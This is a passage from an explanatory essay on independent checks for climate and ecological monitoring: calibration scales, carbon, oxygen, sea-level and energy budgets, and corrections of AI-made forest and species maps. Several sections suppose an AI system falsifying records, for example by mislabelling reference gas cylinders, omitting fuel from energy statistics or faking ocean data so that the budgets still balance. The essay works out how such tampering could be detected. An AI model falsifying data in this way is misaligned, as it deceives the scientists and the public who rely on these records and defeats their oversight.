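In 2021 the laboratory corrected its scale after finding, among other problems, that a little of the CO2 was being lost to materials inside the manometer. The correction raised values near 400 parts per million (ppm) by 0.18 ppm. All stations on that scale had therefore been reading too low, and comparing them with each other could not have revealed the error. The trend barely changed, because the error was nearly the same every year.

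In round-robin tests, organisers send the same cylinders from one laboratory to the next without revealing the concentration, and each laboratory reports what it measures. This catches a laboratory that has copied the scale badly, but not an error in the scale itself, because laboratories that trace their cylinders to Boulder will all agree on the wrong value.

An AI system that ran the central laboratory could exploit this. Suppose it labelled each year's new cylinders a further 0.5 parts per million too low. Every station that switched to the new cylinders would report a rise of 1.9 a year instead of 2.4, although nobody had tampered with the stations. A technician who ran an old and a new cylinder through the same analyser would find a discrepancy that grew each year. To hide this, the AI would have to recall the old cylinders and relabel them too. A cheap defence is to lock away some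 cylinders that never go back to Boulder and have them measured by national standards institutes, which can make reference gas by weighing CO2 and air.

The same laboratory hosts the World Dobson Ozone Calibration Centre, the reference for Dobson's instruments, so two of the four habitability metrics depend partly on that laboratory. Ozone can also be measured with the Brewer instrument, a later design whose reference instruments are in Toronto. But the Dobson and Brewer networks have both relied on a shared set of laboratory measurements of how strongly ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so an error in those measurements would affect both.

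### Shared parts and shared models

Shared hardware has already distorted the global record of ocean salinity. Most Argo floats carry sensors from one manufacturer, Sea-Bird. The floats determine salinity from conductivity, and some of the conductivity sensors Sea-Bird made from about 2015 drifted towards readings that were too salty. As a result, several global datasets overstated how fast the ocean was becoming saltier. The affected floats erred in the same direction even though they were thousands of kilometres apart and run by many countries.

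Software can spread an error more quickly, since one update can reach every analyser of the same make overnight. Suppose each of seven operators has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting falsely. Four false reports are enough to control the median, and the probability of at least four at once is about 1 in 5,000. Now suppose four of the operators use the same AI model, and the model has a 5 percent chance of being one that tampers. The probability rises to at least 1 in 20. Adding stations reduces the first probability, but it does not reduce the second if most of the new stations run the same model.

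If training has given a model a tendency to smooth away alarming readings, each copy will tend to do so in the same situation, whoever employs it, even without communicating with the others. Different instructions from each operator might change this behaviour, but monitoring shouldn't depend on that. Models from different developers are a better choice, though they may have been trained on the same data, as ECMWF's and NOAA's AI forecasting models were. AI systems that audit the stations can share errors in the same way.

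### Two programmes at Mauna Loa

The best-known example of deliberate redundancy is the CO2 record at Mauna Loa. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began it in 1958, and NOAA has kept its own record there since 1974. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm*, explains that the two programmes use separate instruments and different sampling protocols. Scripps also maintains its own calibration scale. A false value in NOAA's primary cylinders in Boulder would therefore make the two records diverge.

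Automated systems at Mauna Loa remove spikes from the volcano's crater and fluctuations caused by plants on the island, and only the hours that pass these filters enter the daily average. An operator could lower the average without changing any readings by loosening the filter on afternoons when air drifts up from the forests below, where leaves have taken up some of its CO2. Separate protocols help protect against this. If both programmes used the same AI system to choose the hours, they would lose that protection even though their instruments remained separate.

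As another comparison, staff regularly fill glass flasks with outside air and send them to a laboratory, which measures the air on a different analyser. Suppose the differences between individual flasks and the station's analyser vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 parts per million. After 50 flasks, the average difference has a standard error of 0.3/√50, or about 0.04, so a falsification of 0.2 in the station's software would be nearly five standard errors. Two laboratories can also measure the same flask in turn.

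As with any other test, staff should fill the flasks at times the station's operator can't predict. If the same laboratory's cylinders calibrate both the flask measurements and the station, comparing the two can't show whether the calibration scale is right.

The two programmes also share a site on Mauna Loa. When the volcano erupted in November 2022, lava cut the road and the power line to the observatory, interrupting both records until staff set up instruments on the neighbouring volcano, Maunakea. Other stations continued to measure, which is why a global network matters as well as a second instrument at the same site. Scripps runs 14 sampling stations, by Rock-Torcivia's count, and NOAA has its own worldwide network.

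### Satellites that carry their own standard

Satellites often depend on the same calibration as the ground stations, which makes them a less independent check. NASA's two Orbiting Carbon Observatories estimate the average CO2 in a column of air from sunlight reflected off the ground. Scientists adjust these estimates to match a network of ground-based spectrometers. They adjusted the spectrometer data to match measurements from aircraft, whose instruments they calibrated with cylinders of gas measured on the Boulder scale. An error in that scale would therefore affect the satellite data as well.

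Engineers have designed missions to avoid this kind of inheritance. TRUTHS, a European satellite that has not yet flown, would carry a radiometer that measures light in terms of electrical power. Sunlight enters a very cold black cavity and warms it slightly. The instrument then closes the shutter and heats the cavity electrically until it reaches the same temperature. If the heater needs a voltage V and a current I, the power of the absorbed light was

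P = V × I

The satellite can repeat this measurement in orbit, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how well a lamp or mirror survived the launch. Other satellites could be calibrated against this one when they view the same scene at the same time. NASA's CLARREO Pathfinder takes a related approach, using the Sun as its reference.

Such a mission would expose errors that other satellites had inherited from a shared standard, but its operator could still transmit false values of V and I. If every space agency then calibrated its instruments against that one satellite, it would become the new common point of failure.

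### Funding and staff in 2026

People currently run all of these reference systems, and in the United States their funding became uncertain during 2026. The administration had proposed closing NOAA's research arm, but early that year Congress largely rejected the cuts and gave the agency about $6.1 billion, according to KGOU's *Federal funding law includes money for Oklahoma weather, climate institutions* (2026).

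Federal grants fund the University of Colorado institute that employs more than half the scientists at the Global Monitoring Laboratory. The government paused those grants on 27 February, and funding for the institute's staff at the laboratory ran out on 24 March. In early April the university told 42 of them, about half the laboratory's staff according to KUNC's *Half of staff at Boulder’s NOAA Global Monitoring Lab face furloughs* (2026), that they would go on unpaid leave from 15 May unless the money came. The university used to cover such delays because it trusted the government to pay, but the institute's director, Waleed Abdalati, said it could no longer take the risk. Newsmax's *Trump Admin Freezes NOAA Funding; Scientists Warn of Fallout* (2026) quotes him as saying of the observations that "it's much easier to break than it is to reconstitute". Both reports predate the deadline,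 and it is unclear whether the leave went ahead.

The administration meanwhile proposed a budget framework that would cut NOAA to $4.5 billion and eliminate its research office. Its fiscal 2027 proposal would also reduce funding for many climate monitoring facilities, including Mauna Loa, as Rock-Torcivia reports. Congress has refused such cuts before, but in the spring a laboratory came close to losing half its staff even after Congress had approved the money.

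Scripps is not a secure fallback. The journalist Revkin reports that the budget for the Keeling record is declining and that a new Keeling Curve Foundation is seeking public and private money for Earth observation. In his account, the measurements have support across political lines. Will Happer, a physicist who considers warnings about global warming greatly exaggerated, told him that he would maintain and improve satellites and ocean buoys if he could. Betsy Weatherhead, who studies observing systems, told Revkin that Earth observation is already reviving, to a significant extent outside the United States.

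The California Institute of Technology (Caltech, 2026) announced on 24 August that NASA had selected it to take over operation of the Orbiting Carbon Observatories. On 1 December it launched a centre to turn the raw data into products for scientists, farmers and forest managers (Caltech, 2026). This puts operation and part of the data processing in one institution, which already hosts the data archive of the ground spectrometers that scientists use to check the satellites. An AI system with access to all of Caltech's computers could therefore alter both sides of the comparison, even if everyone at Caltech acted honestly.

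NOAA may face a gap in its geostationary weather satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth. Gardner (2026), in *Cuts to Satellite Program Add “Uncertainty” and “Risk,” Suggests GAO Report*, counts four in orbit, two operating and two as backups. *Geostationary Weather Satellites*, released on 16 October 2026 by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examines the GeoXO programme that will replace them. In April the Commerce Department approved a smaller version of GeoXO, reducing the satellites from six to four, the instruments from five to two, and the expected cost from $19.6 billion to $13 billion. NOAA had not yet completed an independent estimate of the new cost.

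NOAA's policy requires two working satellites and a spare. GAO projects that the current spare will wear out in October 2032, some months before the first GeoXO satellite is ready for full service. If either working satellite failed in those months, there would be a gap in the data. *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that GAO also found it unclear whether GeoXO will match what the current satellites can do, and that NOAA accepted GAO's recommendations. In March, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's Progress Implementing the GeoXO Satellite Program* (2026) found the programme's progress adequate, though it too advised better planning against a gap.

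Gaps in measurement lose data and also make records easier to falsify. When a new instrument replaces an old one, analysts normally run both side by side and use the average difference between them to join the two records. If the old instrument fails first, they have to estimate that difference from a model or a third instrument, and whoever makes the estimate can choose a value that hides a real change. Staff shortages also make falsification easier, because a laboratory that loses half its people can either measure less or hand more of the work to software.

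### A test for independence

The limit of fewer than half gives a practical way to test whether a network is independent. For each thing that stations might share, people can count how many of them depend on the same one. If that group is half the network or more, a single failure or act of tampering there can control the median. An invented network of seven stations, each with a different name on the door, might look like this:

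| What the stations share | Largest group sharing it | Median protected if that group is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and firmware | 5 of 7 | No |
| Calibration standard | 7 of 7 | No |
| Code, including AI models | 4 of 7 | No |
| Staff or employer | 2 of 7 | Yes |
| Source of funding | 3 of 7 | Yes |

One falsified gas standard would be enough to corrupt the network's measurements, although counting only the owners would suggest that the network could tolerate three false stations. Funding belongs on the list because a funder can close stations or put pressure on their staff without touching an instrument.

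Stations may not disclose everything they share, so people should also look at how closely the records agree. If two stations measure the same air with independent random errors of 0.1 parts per million each, the differences between them should scatter by √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. A scatter of 0.02 is too small for independent errors and suggests that the records have an input in common or that one operator is copying the other. A falsifier can add random noise to hide this, so normal scatter is only weak evidence of independence. A more direct test is to give one group a cylinder with a deliberately wrong label. If the other groups' readings shift too, the groups are sharing something.

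By this count, the two programmes at Mauna Loa do well on instruments, calibration and code, and less well on their site and the security of their funding. If their two scales disagreed, people would know that one was wrong but not which, as in 1984. Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies maintains a third CO2 scale, which it makes by weighing gases, so people could identify a single false scale by comparing it with the other two.

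## Physical budgets as a test of reported values

Comparing stations doesn't reveal errors that come from a shared calibration standard or operator. Physical laws make it possible to also compare instruments that measure different quantities. Carbon, water and energy can move but don't disappear, so whatever leaves one place must turn up in another. If people release 11 billion tonnes of carbon in a year and the air gains 6, the oceans and the land must have taken up the other 5.

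Scientists call such a sum a budget. The residual is what is left unexplained after they add up measured terms that should balance. If someone lowers one term by an amount δ, the residual changes by δ, and to hide this they must alter another term to match. They can also hide δ among the measurement errors. If the terms have independent errors s₁, s₂ and so on, the residual's uncertainty is

s = √(s₁² + s₂² + …)

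A falsification much smaller than s will go unnoticed, however carefully people do the sum.

### The carbon budget

An international group of more than a hundred scientists publishes a carbon budget every year. Friedlingstein, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, define the imbalance as

B = F + D − (G + S + L)

F is the carbon from fossil fuels and cement, and D the carbon from deforestation and other changes in land use. G is the growth of carbon in the air, S the uptake by the oceans and L the uptake by plants and soils. The fossil term comes from energy statistics, G from air-sampling stations, and S from ocean models and measurements of CO2 in seawater. Models supply most of the two land terms. In billions of tonnes of carbon (GtC) a year, with uncertainties of one standard deviation, the values are:

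| Term | 2024 | Average, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels and cement (F) | 10.3 ± 0.5 | 9.8 ± 0.5 |
| Land-use change (D) | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 1.4 ± 0.7 |
| Growth in the air (G) | 7.9 ± 0.2 | 5.6 ± 0.02 |
| Ocean uptake (S) | 3.4 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 0.4 |
| Land uptake (L) | 1.9 ± 1.1 | 2.4 ± 0.8 |
| Imbalance (B) | −1.7 | about 0 |

The carbon budget for 2024 is out of balance by 1.7 GtC, more than the United States emits from fossil fuels in a year. Much of the gap comes from timing. During the El Niño of 2023 and 2024, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, tropical land took up less carbon than usual. Some of the extra CO2 was already in the air in 2023 but probably reached the surface stations only in 2024. A whole-atmosphere estimate from one of NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatories puts CO2 growth in 2024 at 3.20 parts per million (ppm), compared with 3.73 ppm at the stations. Using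 the satellite figure shrinks the imbalance from −1.7 to −0.6 GtC.

Over the full decade, the terms balance almost exactly. But if their errors are independent, the decade's imbalance has an uncertainty of about 1.2 GtC a year, so either the close balance is partly luck or the terms share information.

### Hiding a billion tonnes of carbon a year

Suppose an AI system that compiles the world's energy statistics starts leaving out fuel containing 1 GtC a year, slightly more than India's fossil emissions. Over the long run, about 45 percent of what people emit has stayed in the air, though the share was 50 percent in 2015–2024. One ppm of CO2 corresponds to 2.124 GtC, so the air would show an unexplained extra growth of

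0.45 × 1 / 2.124 ≈ 0.21 ppm a year

The stations can measure this, because the hidden emissions would have added 2.1 ppm after ten years, and the stations' global growth rate is uncertain by about 0.085 ppm in a single year. However, that uncertainty is for the average at the surface, which in 2024 differed from the satellite's estimate for the whole atmosphere by 0.53 ppm. People also need the full budget to determine whether the extra carbon came from hidden fuel or was carbon that a forest failed to absorb, because station data can't distinguish the two.

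In the full budget, the omission lowers the imbalance by the whole 1 GtC, because good estimates of ocean and land uptake already include the carbon that went there. Friedlingstein and colleagues report that discrepancies of up to about 1 GtC persist on timescales from years to decades. If one year's imbalance has a standard deviation of 1 GtC and the years are independent, the average over n years has a standard error of 1/√n GtC. After nine years, the omission would put the average three standard errors below that of a long honest record. But one year's imbalance tends to resemble the last. If successive years have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is about three times as large, and a shift of three standard errors takes about 27 years to appear.

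So even an omission the size of India's emissions could take one to three decades to show up in the global budget, and longer if the AI phased it in gradually. Analysts might also attribute the gap to their models of land and ocean uptake, which they have good reasons to revise. The 2025 edition cut estimated land uptake by 19 percent, or roughly 0.6 GtC a year for 2015–2024, because the models had assumed too much forest. It also raised estimated ocean uptake by 0.2 GtC. Both corrections rest on published evidence, but a plausible revision of similar size could account for much of an omitted gigatonne.

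The AI that hides 0.5 ppm of growth a year by mislabelling reference gas would leave about 1.1 GtC a year out of the reported atmospheric increase, and the budget imbalance would rise by that amount. The ocean and land models take the reported concentration as an input, so they would calculate slightly smaller uptake, widening the gap and making the falsification easier to detect.

Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that the latest edition of the budget projects a 0.4 percent fall in fossil emissions for 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2, the first fall since 2020. That is about 0.04 GtC, roughly a thirtieth of the uncertainty in a ten-year imbalance, so confirming it depends on the energy statistics and on checks closer to the sources of the emissions.

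### Oxygen as a second constraint

Burning fuel uses up oxygen, and plants release it as they grow. Seawater absorbs CO2 without releasing oxygen. Oxygen measurements can therefore separate land uptake of CO2 from ocean uptake without a vegetation model.

For each molecule of CO2 produced, coal uses about 1.17 molecules of oxygen, oil 1.44 and natural gas 1.95. At the 2024 mix of fuels and cement, this averages about 1.37. Land plants release about 1.05 molecules for each molecule of CO2 they take up. With N for the net uptake by land after deforestation (L − D), the two budgets are

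change in CO2 = F − N − S

change in O2 = −1.37 F + 1.05 N + Z

Z is the oxygen that escapes from the sea as it warms. A small correction accounts for metal refining. All terms are numbers of molecules in the same unit, so one unit of oxygen matches one unit of CO2. The second equation gives N, and the first then gives S.

If the statistics understate F by 1 GtC, the calculated N is too low by 1.37/1.05, or 1.3 GtC, and S is too high by 0.3 GtC. The hidden emissions look like a drop in land uptake, which analysts can compare with the vegetation models. For 2015–2024, the oxygen method gives a net land uptake of 0.7 ± 0.8 GtC a year, against 1.0 ± 1.0 in the main budget, and an ocean uptake of 3.5 ± 0.5, against 3.2 ± 0.4. Hidden emissions would shift the oxygen results in these directions, but the differences are far too small to be evidence of any. Even a shift of 1.3 GtC would only be about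 as large as the uncertainty of the comparison.

Measuring oxygen is a better check on deforestation. It captures the net effect of all land, so it doesn't depend on governments reporting how much forest they cleared. If a country cleared forest secretly, the measured net effect would still change, though only a very large clearance would stand out.

### Sea level and energy

The sea rises because its water expands as it warms and because ice and water from the land flow into it:

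total rise = thermal expansion + added water

A separate system can measure each term in the sea-level budget. Satellites with radar altimeters measure the height of the sea surface, Argo floats measure the temperatures scientists use to calculate expansion, and pairs of satellites such as GRACE detect the added water through its gravity. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the total rise for 2006–2018 at 3.7 millimetres a year, with a 90 percent range of 3.2 to 4.2. Expansion contributed 1.4 (0.7 to 2.1), and melting ice and other water from the land added 2.2, so the residual was about 0.1.

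These ranges are wide enough to hide a large falsification. If the errors are independent, the residual is uncertain by about 0.9 millimetres a year. Someone who halved the reported warming of the sea would reduce the calculated thermal expansion by 0.7 millimetres a year and raise the residual to 0.8, just inside that range. Researchers could probably detect more falsification by comparing the records month by month, since a falsifier would then also have to imitate the sea's response to every El Niño.

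The energy budget has two main sides. Satellites measure the sunlight that reaches Earth and the radiation that leaves it, and almost all of the difference should turn up as heat in the oceans:

sunlight received − sunlight reflected − heat radiated = heat gained by ocean, land, ice and air

Earth receives about 340 watts per square metre, reflects 100 and radiates roughly 239, which leaves an imbalance of around 1. Over the whole planet, an imbalance of 1 watt per square metre adds 1.6 × 10²² joules a year. The imbalance is growing. CleanTechnica's *How a record high energy imbalance is driving global warming* (2026) describes the fourth edition of an annual report in which dozens of scientists found a record imbalance.

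An error of 1 percent in the outgoing radiation would be over 3 watts per square meter, several times the imbalance. NASA therefore adjusts the absolute level of its main radiation record, within the instruments' uncertainty, to match the heat gain that ocean measurements showed for 2005 to 2015. As a result, the satellites can't show whether the average ocean warming measured for that decade was correct. If someone had made every float report too little warming in those years, the satellite record would contain the same error.

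Each record does provide a check on the other's changes over time. From mid-2005 to mid-2019, the satellite record showed the imbalance growing by 0.50 ± 0.47 watts per square metre per decade, and the record based mainly on ocean measurements showed 0.43 ± 0.40. Those uncertainties are wide, but the two records also rise and fall together from year to year, which would be unlikely if someone had invented either one.

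### The false ocean cooling of 2003–2005

In 2006 John Lyman, Josh Willis and Gregory Johnson reported that the upper 750 metres of the ocean had lost 3.2 × 10²² joules of heat between 2003 and 2005. The loss was almost three times as large as its estimated uncertainty, which included the error from measuring only parts of the ocean.

The reported ocean cooling was inconsistent with both the energy budget and the sea-level budget. Averaged over two years and the whole planet's surface, the heat loss was about 1 watt per square metre, but radiation satellites recorded no corresponding change. Cooling on that scale should also have lowered sea level by roughly 4 millimetres over the two years as the water contracted, but altimeters showed it rising by about 3 millimetres a year. To offset the contraction and produce the observed rise, water from the land would have had to add 10 millimetres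 in two years, or around 1,800 billion tonnes a year, which is three times the ice loss the IPCC later gave for 2006–2018.

A residual doesn't show which term is wrong. An altimeter fault would have affected only the sea-level budget, and a fault in the radiation satellites would have affected only the energy budget. Ocean temperature was a term in both, so it was the likely source of the error. Willis and his colleagues compared the readings by type of instrument, which the original analysis had not done, and in 2007 they reported two faults with effects of about the same size.

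One error was in a batch of Argo floats, many of them in the Atlantic, that matched temperatures with the wrong pressures and so made the water seem too cold. The other was in the older probes that ships drop overboard. These have no pressure sensor, so software calculates their depth from how long they have been falling. The software placed them too deep, and because water generally gets colder with depth, each reading was too warm for its assigned depth. Most of the apparent cooling came from floats replacing probes between 2003 and 2005, which reduced the warm errors that had dominated the data and added some cold ones.

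The episode is good evidence that budgets can expose a false record that passed its own statistical tests. But the error was very large, and nobody was trying to hide it. If a falsifier had removed a tenth as much heat from the record, both budgets would still have balanced within their uncertainties.

A budget can also reveal slow errors, even when the affected instruments share the same fault. After about 2016 the sea-level budget stopped balancing. Researchers traced part of the gap to Argo floats whose salinity sensors had drifted and were reading too high. Saltier water is denser, so the false readings made the sea appear to shrink. The apparent rise in salinity was suspicious in itself, because the ocean's total salt hardly changes in a few years. Drift in an instrument on one of the altimeter satellites explained some of the rest of the gap.

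### Terms with shared inputs

The budgets would be stronger tests if every term came from separate data. The ocean and land models in the carbon budget use the measured CO2 concentration. According to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, the 22 vegetation models in the average all reproduce the land uptake observed in the 1990s. Requiring this match is a sensible way to exclude bad models, but it makes a balanced budget less surprising.

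Friedlingstein and colleagues also compare their budget with 14 atmospheric inversions, which use measured concentrations and models of how air moves to estimate emissions and uptake. The inversions assume fossil emissions are well known, and they always balance by design. If the statistics omit a gigatonne of fuel, an inversion will assign that carbon to the land or the ocean. The satellite estimate of CO2 growth starts from profiles tied to NOAA's flask measurements. The oxygen method uses NOAA's CO2 growth rate, the reported fossil emissions and NOAA's record of ocean heat.

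For the most recent year, the budget may provide no test at all. The 2025 edition projected land uptake for 2025 by subtracting the other terms from emissions, so the imbalance for that year was zero by definition. A false value in any other term would only have changed the land figure. Land uptake also varies more than any other term, so an odd value is easy to excuse. ERR's *USA-Iraani sõda lükkas maailma süsinikuheite üle pika aja langusesse* reports that the next edition found a record uptake for 2025 after a weak 2024, with the caution that models do not always capture the full effects of drought.

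Better measurements would narrow these uncertainties, but CO2 measurements at the sea surface, one of the main sources of data, have covered less and less of the ocean since about 2016. Coverage is back to the level of the mid-2000s, a decline that Friedlingstein and colleagues call "highly worrisome". With fewer measurements, the ocean term depends more on models and interpolation, and a falsifier could change it by a larger amount without being detected.

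### Falsifying every term to match

To hide half of the ocean's warming without leaving even a small residual, an AI system would have to lower the temperatures reported by the Argo floats. It would then have to either lower the altimeter readings by 0.7 millimetres a year or invent 250 billion tonnes a year of extra water. It would probably alter the altimeter readings, because the extra water would need a source and reporting faster melting would defeat the purpose. It would also have to flatten the growth in the energy imbalance measured by the radiation satellites. The oxygen budget would need to change too, because a warming sea releases oxygen.

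Several space agencies, about 30 countries with floats, and a few oxygen laboratories currently run these systems. If an AI controlled one system and altered its data, the change would leave a residual that the other operators could find if it was large enough. The budgets are valuable mainly because hiding such a change would require control of instruments that have different owners and work on different physical principles.

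If one AI ran all the monitoring networks, the budgets would offer little protection. It could run a climate model with slower warming and publish the output as if each network had measured its part. The model conserves energy and water, so the false figures would balance. The AI could also add realistic errors so that the figures did not balance suspiciously well.

The AI would still have to deal with measurements outside its control, such as harbour tide gauges and marked posts in the water that anyone can read. A falsification of 0.7 millimetres a year adds up to 14 millimetres after 20 years. One harbour's gauge can't prove a discrepancy that small, because the ground beneath it may be sinking or rising by a similar amount, but a few hundred gauges could if land movement were measured separately. The AI would have to falsify those gauges' readings too, or persuade people that the land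 was moving.

### Harms that leave no global residual

Carbon dioxide and ocean heat each appear in a budget, but total ozone has no comparable one. Sunlight continually creates ozone and chemical reactions destroy it, so there is no fixed amount to account for. Chemists can calculate how much ozone there should be from the amounts of the gases that destroy it, but comparing measurements with a model is a weaker test than checking them against a conservation law.

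Forest cover enters the carbon budget only through the land-use term, which has an uncertainty of 0.7 GtC, half its average value. Carbon emissions from deforestation and forest-degradation fires in South America fell from 334 million tonnes in 2024 to 35 million in 2025 up to mid-October, likely in connection with the end of the El Niño. If someone had faked this drop by deleting fires from the satellite data, the change of 0.3 GtC would have been less than half the uncertainty of the land-use term alone.

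A global sum can also be right while its parts are wrong. If an operator falsely reports that some of the heat in a sea with dying coral is in an empty stretch of the Pacific, the energy and sea-level totals stay almost the same. To detect this, someone would have to measure the temperature of the sea with the coral.

A physical balance can be used to check reports of poisons locally. The mercury that enters a lake must either stay in the water, mud or fish, or leave again, so an inspector with independent samples can test a factory's figures. But the amounts are far too small to affect any planetary total, and someone has to sample that particular lake. Species can't be checked this way, even locally. If a frog species disappears from a valley, its carbon passes into other organisms, the soil and the air, and every physical budget still balances. People have to look for the species themselves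 to find out whether a species list is true.

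## Checking AI-made ecological maps against field plots

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so a few good stations can reveal a lot about all of it, but a visit to one patch of forest reveals very little about the next valley. Soil is even more uneven. Its carbon content can differ severalfold across a single field, and measuring it requires digging because satellites observe only the surface. Animals are hard to count because they move and hide. No physical conservation law limits what an operator can report about forests, soil or animals.

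Ecological figures also depend on definitions, so honest experts can disagree about them indefinitely in a way they wouldn't about the amount of CO2 in a flask. For example, two foresters may never agree on whether a heavily thinned stand is still forest. AI systems also increasingly make the maps and species lists by classifying images and sound, which makes ordinary errors common, and a falsified entry looks the same as one of these errors.

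### Errors in forest-loss maps

Global Forest Change is a widely used map of yearly tree-cover loss, which a trained algorithm derives from Landsat images at a resolution of about 30 metres. In *Accuracy assessment of the Global Forest Change tree cover loss*, Druga, Šagát and Rusinko (2026) checked the map in northern Slovakia. They randomly selected 1,000 pixels mapped as tree-cover loss between 2016 and 2022 and 1,000 mapped as intact. Three people independently judged every pixel from sharper Sentinel-2 satellite images, without seeing the map's classifications. They confirmed 78 percent of the mapped loss, and the map included 96 percent of the losses they saw.

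Druga and colleagues cautiously conclude that the map overstates loss. But the 96 percent depends on a sample with as many lost pixels as intact ones, and most forests have far more intact ones. About 3 percent of the pixels mapped as intact (30 of 899) had lost their trees. Suppose a map with these error rates shows loss on 5 percent of a forest. False alarms make up 1.1 percent of the forest and missed losses 3.2 percent, so the true loss is about 7 percent, and the map shows little more than half of it. To tell whether a total is too high or too low, people therefore need to know how much area each class covers as well as the accuracy rates.

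Small clearings are the map's main weakness. Druga and colleagues cite a study in Atlantic Canada where the map detected about 90 percent or more of the cuts larger than 7 hectares, but only 59 percent of those between 1 and 2 hectares. In Madagascar it detected 19 percent of selective logging, and in southern Japan it found 11 percent of the patches of loss people had identified in aerial images. But in one part of Amazonia, it overstated loss by 55 to 100 percent.

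Official records aren't a perfect reference either. Across Slovakia in 2019–2023, forestry workers' logging records and the map gave almost the same total, 10,522 and 10,586 hectares respectively. But in the Dobroč district, where the map showed much more loss than the records, Druga and colleagues checked satellite images of six randomly chosen forest units. In most of them, the records badly understated the loss, while the map moderately overstated it.

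In 2015, Mexico estimated its deforestation by comparing satellite maps from two dates. The estimate was for REDD+, the UN framework for rewarding countries that reduce deforestation. In 2020, Mexico replaced it with an estimate from a systematic sample, which suggested that the first had been about three times too high, according to UN-REDD.

### Errors in species identification

*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviews 201 articles on AI for camera traps, which are unattended cameras that photograph passing animals. Only 62 percent of the studies tested a system beyond its training data, for example at new sites. Where researchers measured the effect, performance fell by between six and nearly 70 percentage points. One detector scored 96 percent in testing but 26 percent in the field, because its developers had not properly separated the test images from the training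 images. *Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with satellite maps, which look more accurate than they are when the test points lie close to the training points.

Much of the drop occurs because a fixed camera always shows the same trees, so a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. One system's accuracy rose from 57 to 95 percent when researchers cropped the pictures to show only the animal. Models trained on images from many places do better at new sites, and a few hundred local images per species usually restore most of the lost performance. But somebody has to collect and label those images, and only 10 of the 201 studies covered Latin America, while 75 covered Europe.

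General-purpose AI models have trouble identifying rare species. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is no longer the company's newest model, on 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species found in Colombia. The model named the right species 9.5 percent of the time, with accuracy ranging from 2.6 percent for amphibians to 18.9 percent for reptiles. The test was deliberately hard, since the prompt demanded a species name even when the model was unsure, and the sample wasn't meant to reflect what a visitor to Colombia would see. Accuracy was lowest for species with few public photographs and for recently described ones, and Anthropic's and Google's models showed a similar pattern.

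Results for sound also vary. *Patterns of Vocal Activity of the Chinese Bamboo Partridge Using BirdNET Analyzer* reports that BirdNET, the network that assigns recordings to bird species, found only 16.6 percent of the partridge's calls. When a version adapted to local recordings reported the bird, it was right about half the time. But *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* found that the network can match experts in a European city. BirdNET covers more than 6,500 species, so neither result is strong evidence of how well it identifies the rest. For *Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions*, researchers ran BirdNET on nearly 10 million three-second clips. They treated its labels as predictions rather than detections and set a separate confidence threshold for each species.

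How much these errors matter depends on what people calculate from the labels. Alsini reports that estimates of occupancy, the share of sites where a species lives, can stay reliable with up to about 20 percent of labels wrong. When errors were too frequent, occupancy models overestimated occupancy by up to 166 percent.

### Correcting the map with a random sample

Error rates from Slovakia or Colombia can't show how wrong a different map is, especially if its operator wants it to be wrong. But people can measure the error themselves by checking a random sample of places. The corrected figure is

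corrected figure = mean of the map + mean of (checked value − map value) over the sample

For forest loss, each value is 1 if the trees are gone and 0 if they are standing. In an invented case, an AI-made map shows loss on 2 percent of a region. People check 1,000 random plots and find 40 losses that the map missed and 10 false alarms. The difference is +1 at 40 plots, −1 at 10 and 0 at 950, so its mean is 30/1,000, or 3 percent, and the corrected loss is

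2% + 3% = 5%

The variance of the differences is 50/1,000 − 0.03² = 0.0491. The standard error is √(0.0491/1,000), or 0.7 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, about 1.4 points. The true loss probably lies between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, and the map's 2 percent is well outside that range.

The correction works whatever caused the map's errors. If the AI had erased every loss from the map, the first term would be zero, but the plots would show about 50 missed losses, and the result would still be about 5 percent. So people can use a map even if they don't trust its operator.

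An inaccurate map does make the estimate less precise. Ignoring this one and counting the roughly 50 plots without trees would give an estimate of 5 percent with nearly the same margin of error. If the map had only 5 missed losses and 5 false alarms in the sample, the margin would shrink to 0.6 percentage points. Reaching that margin without a map would take about 4,750 plots.

Remote sensing specialists call this approach design-based area estimation, because its validity depends on how people drew the sample, not on any assumption about the map. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current international protocol. Machine-learning researchers call the same estimator prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) includes an example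 on deforestation in the Amazon, with 1,596 field-checked locations. With a model's predictions, 21 of these locations were enough to reach a conclusion that required 35 without the predictions.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians published the formula in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this for averages, and extend the method to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

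corrected figure = mean of checked values + λ × (mean of the map − mean of the map at the plots)

With λ = 1 this is the original estimator, and with λ = 0 it does not use the map. In the invented case the best weight is about 0.46, which cuts the margin from 1.4 to 1.3 points.

If developers train the model on the plots used to check it, the model fits those plots unusually well and the correction comes out too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) solves this by dividing the plots into, for example, ten groups and predicting each group with a model trained on the other nine. On 3,192 labelled locations, this gave narrower ranges for deforestation than field checks alone or ordinary prediction-powered inference. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes related methods for weighted, stratified and clustered samples. Field crews often need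 these methods because plots close together are cheaper to visit.

### How a bad sample hides the loss

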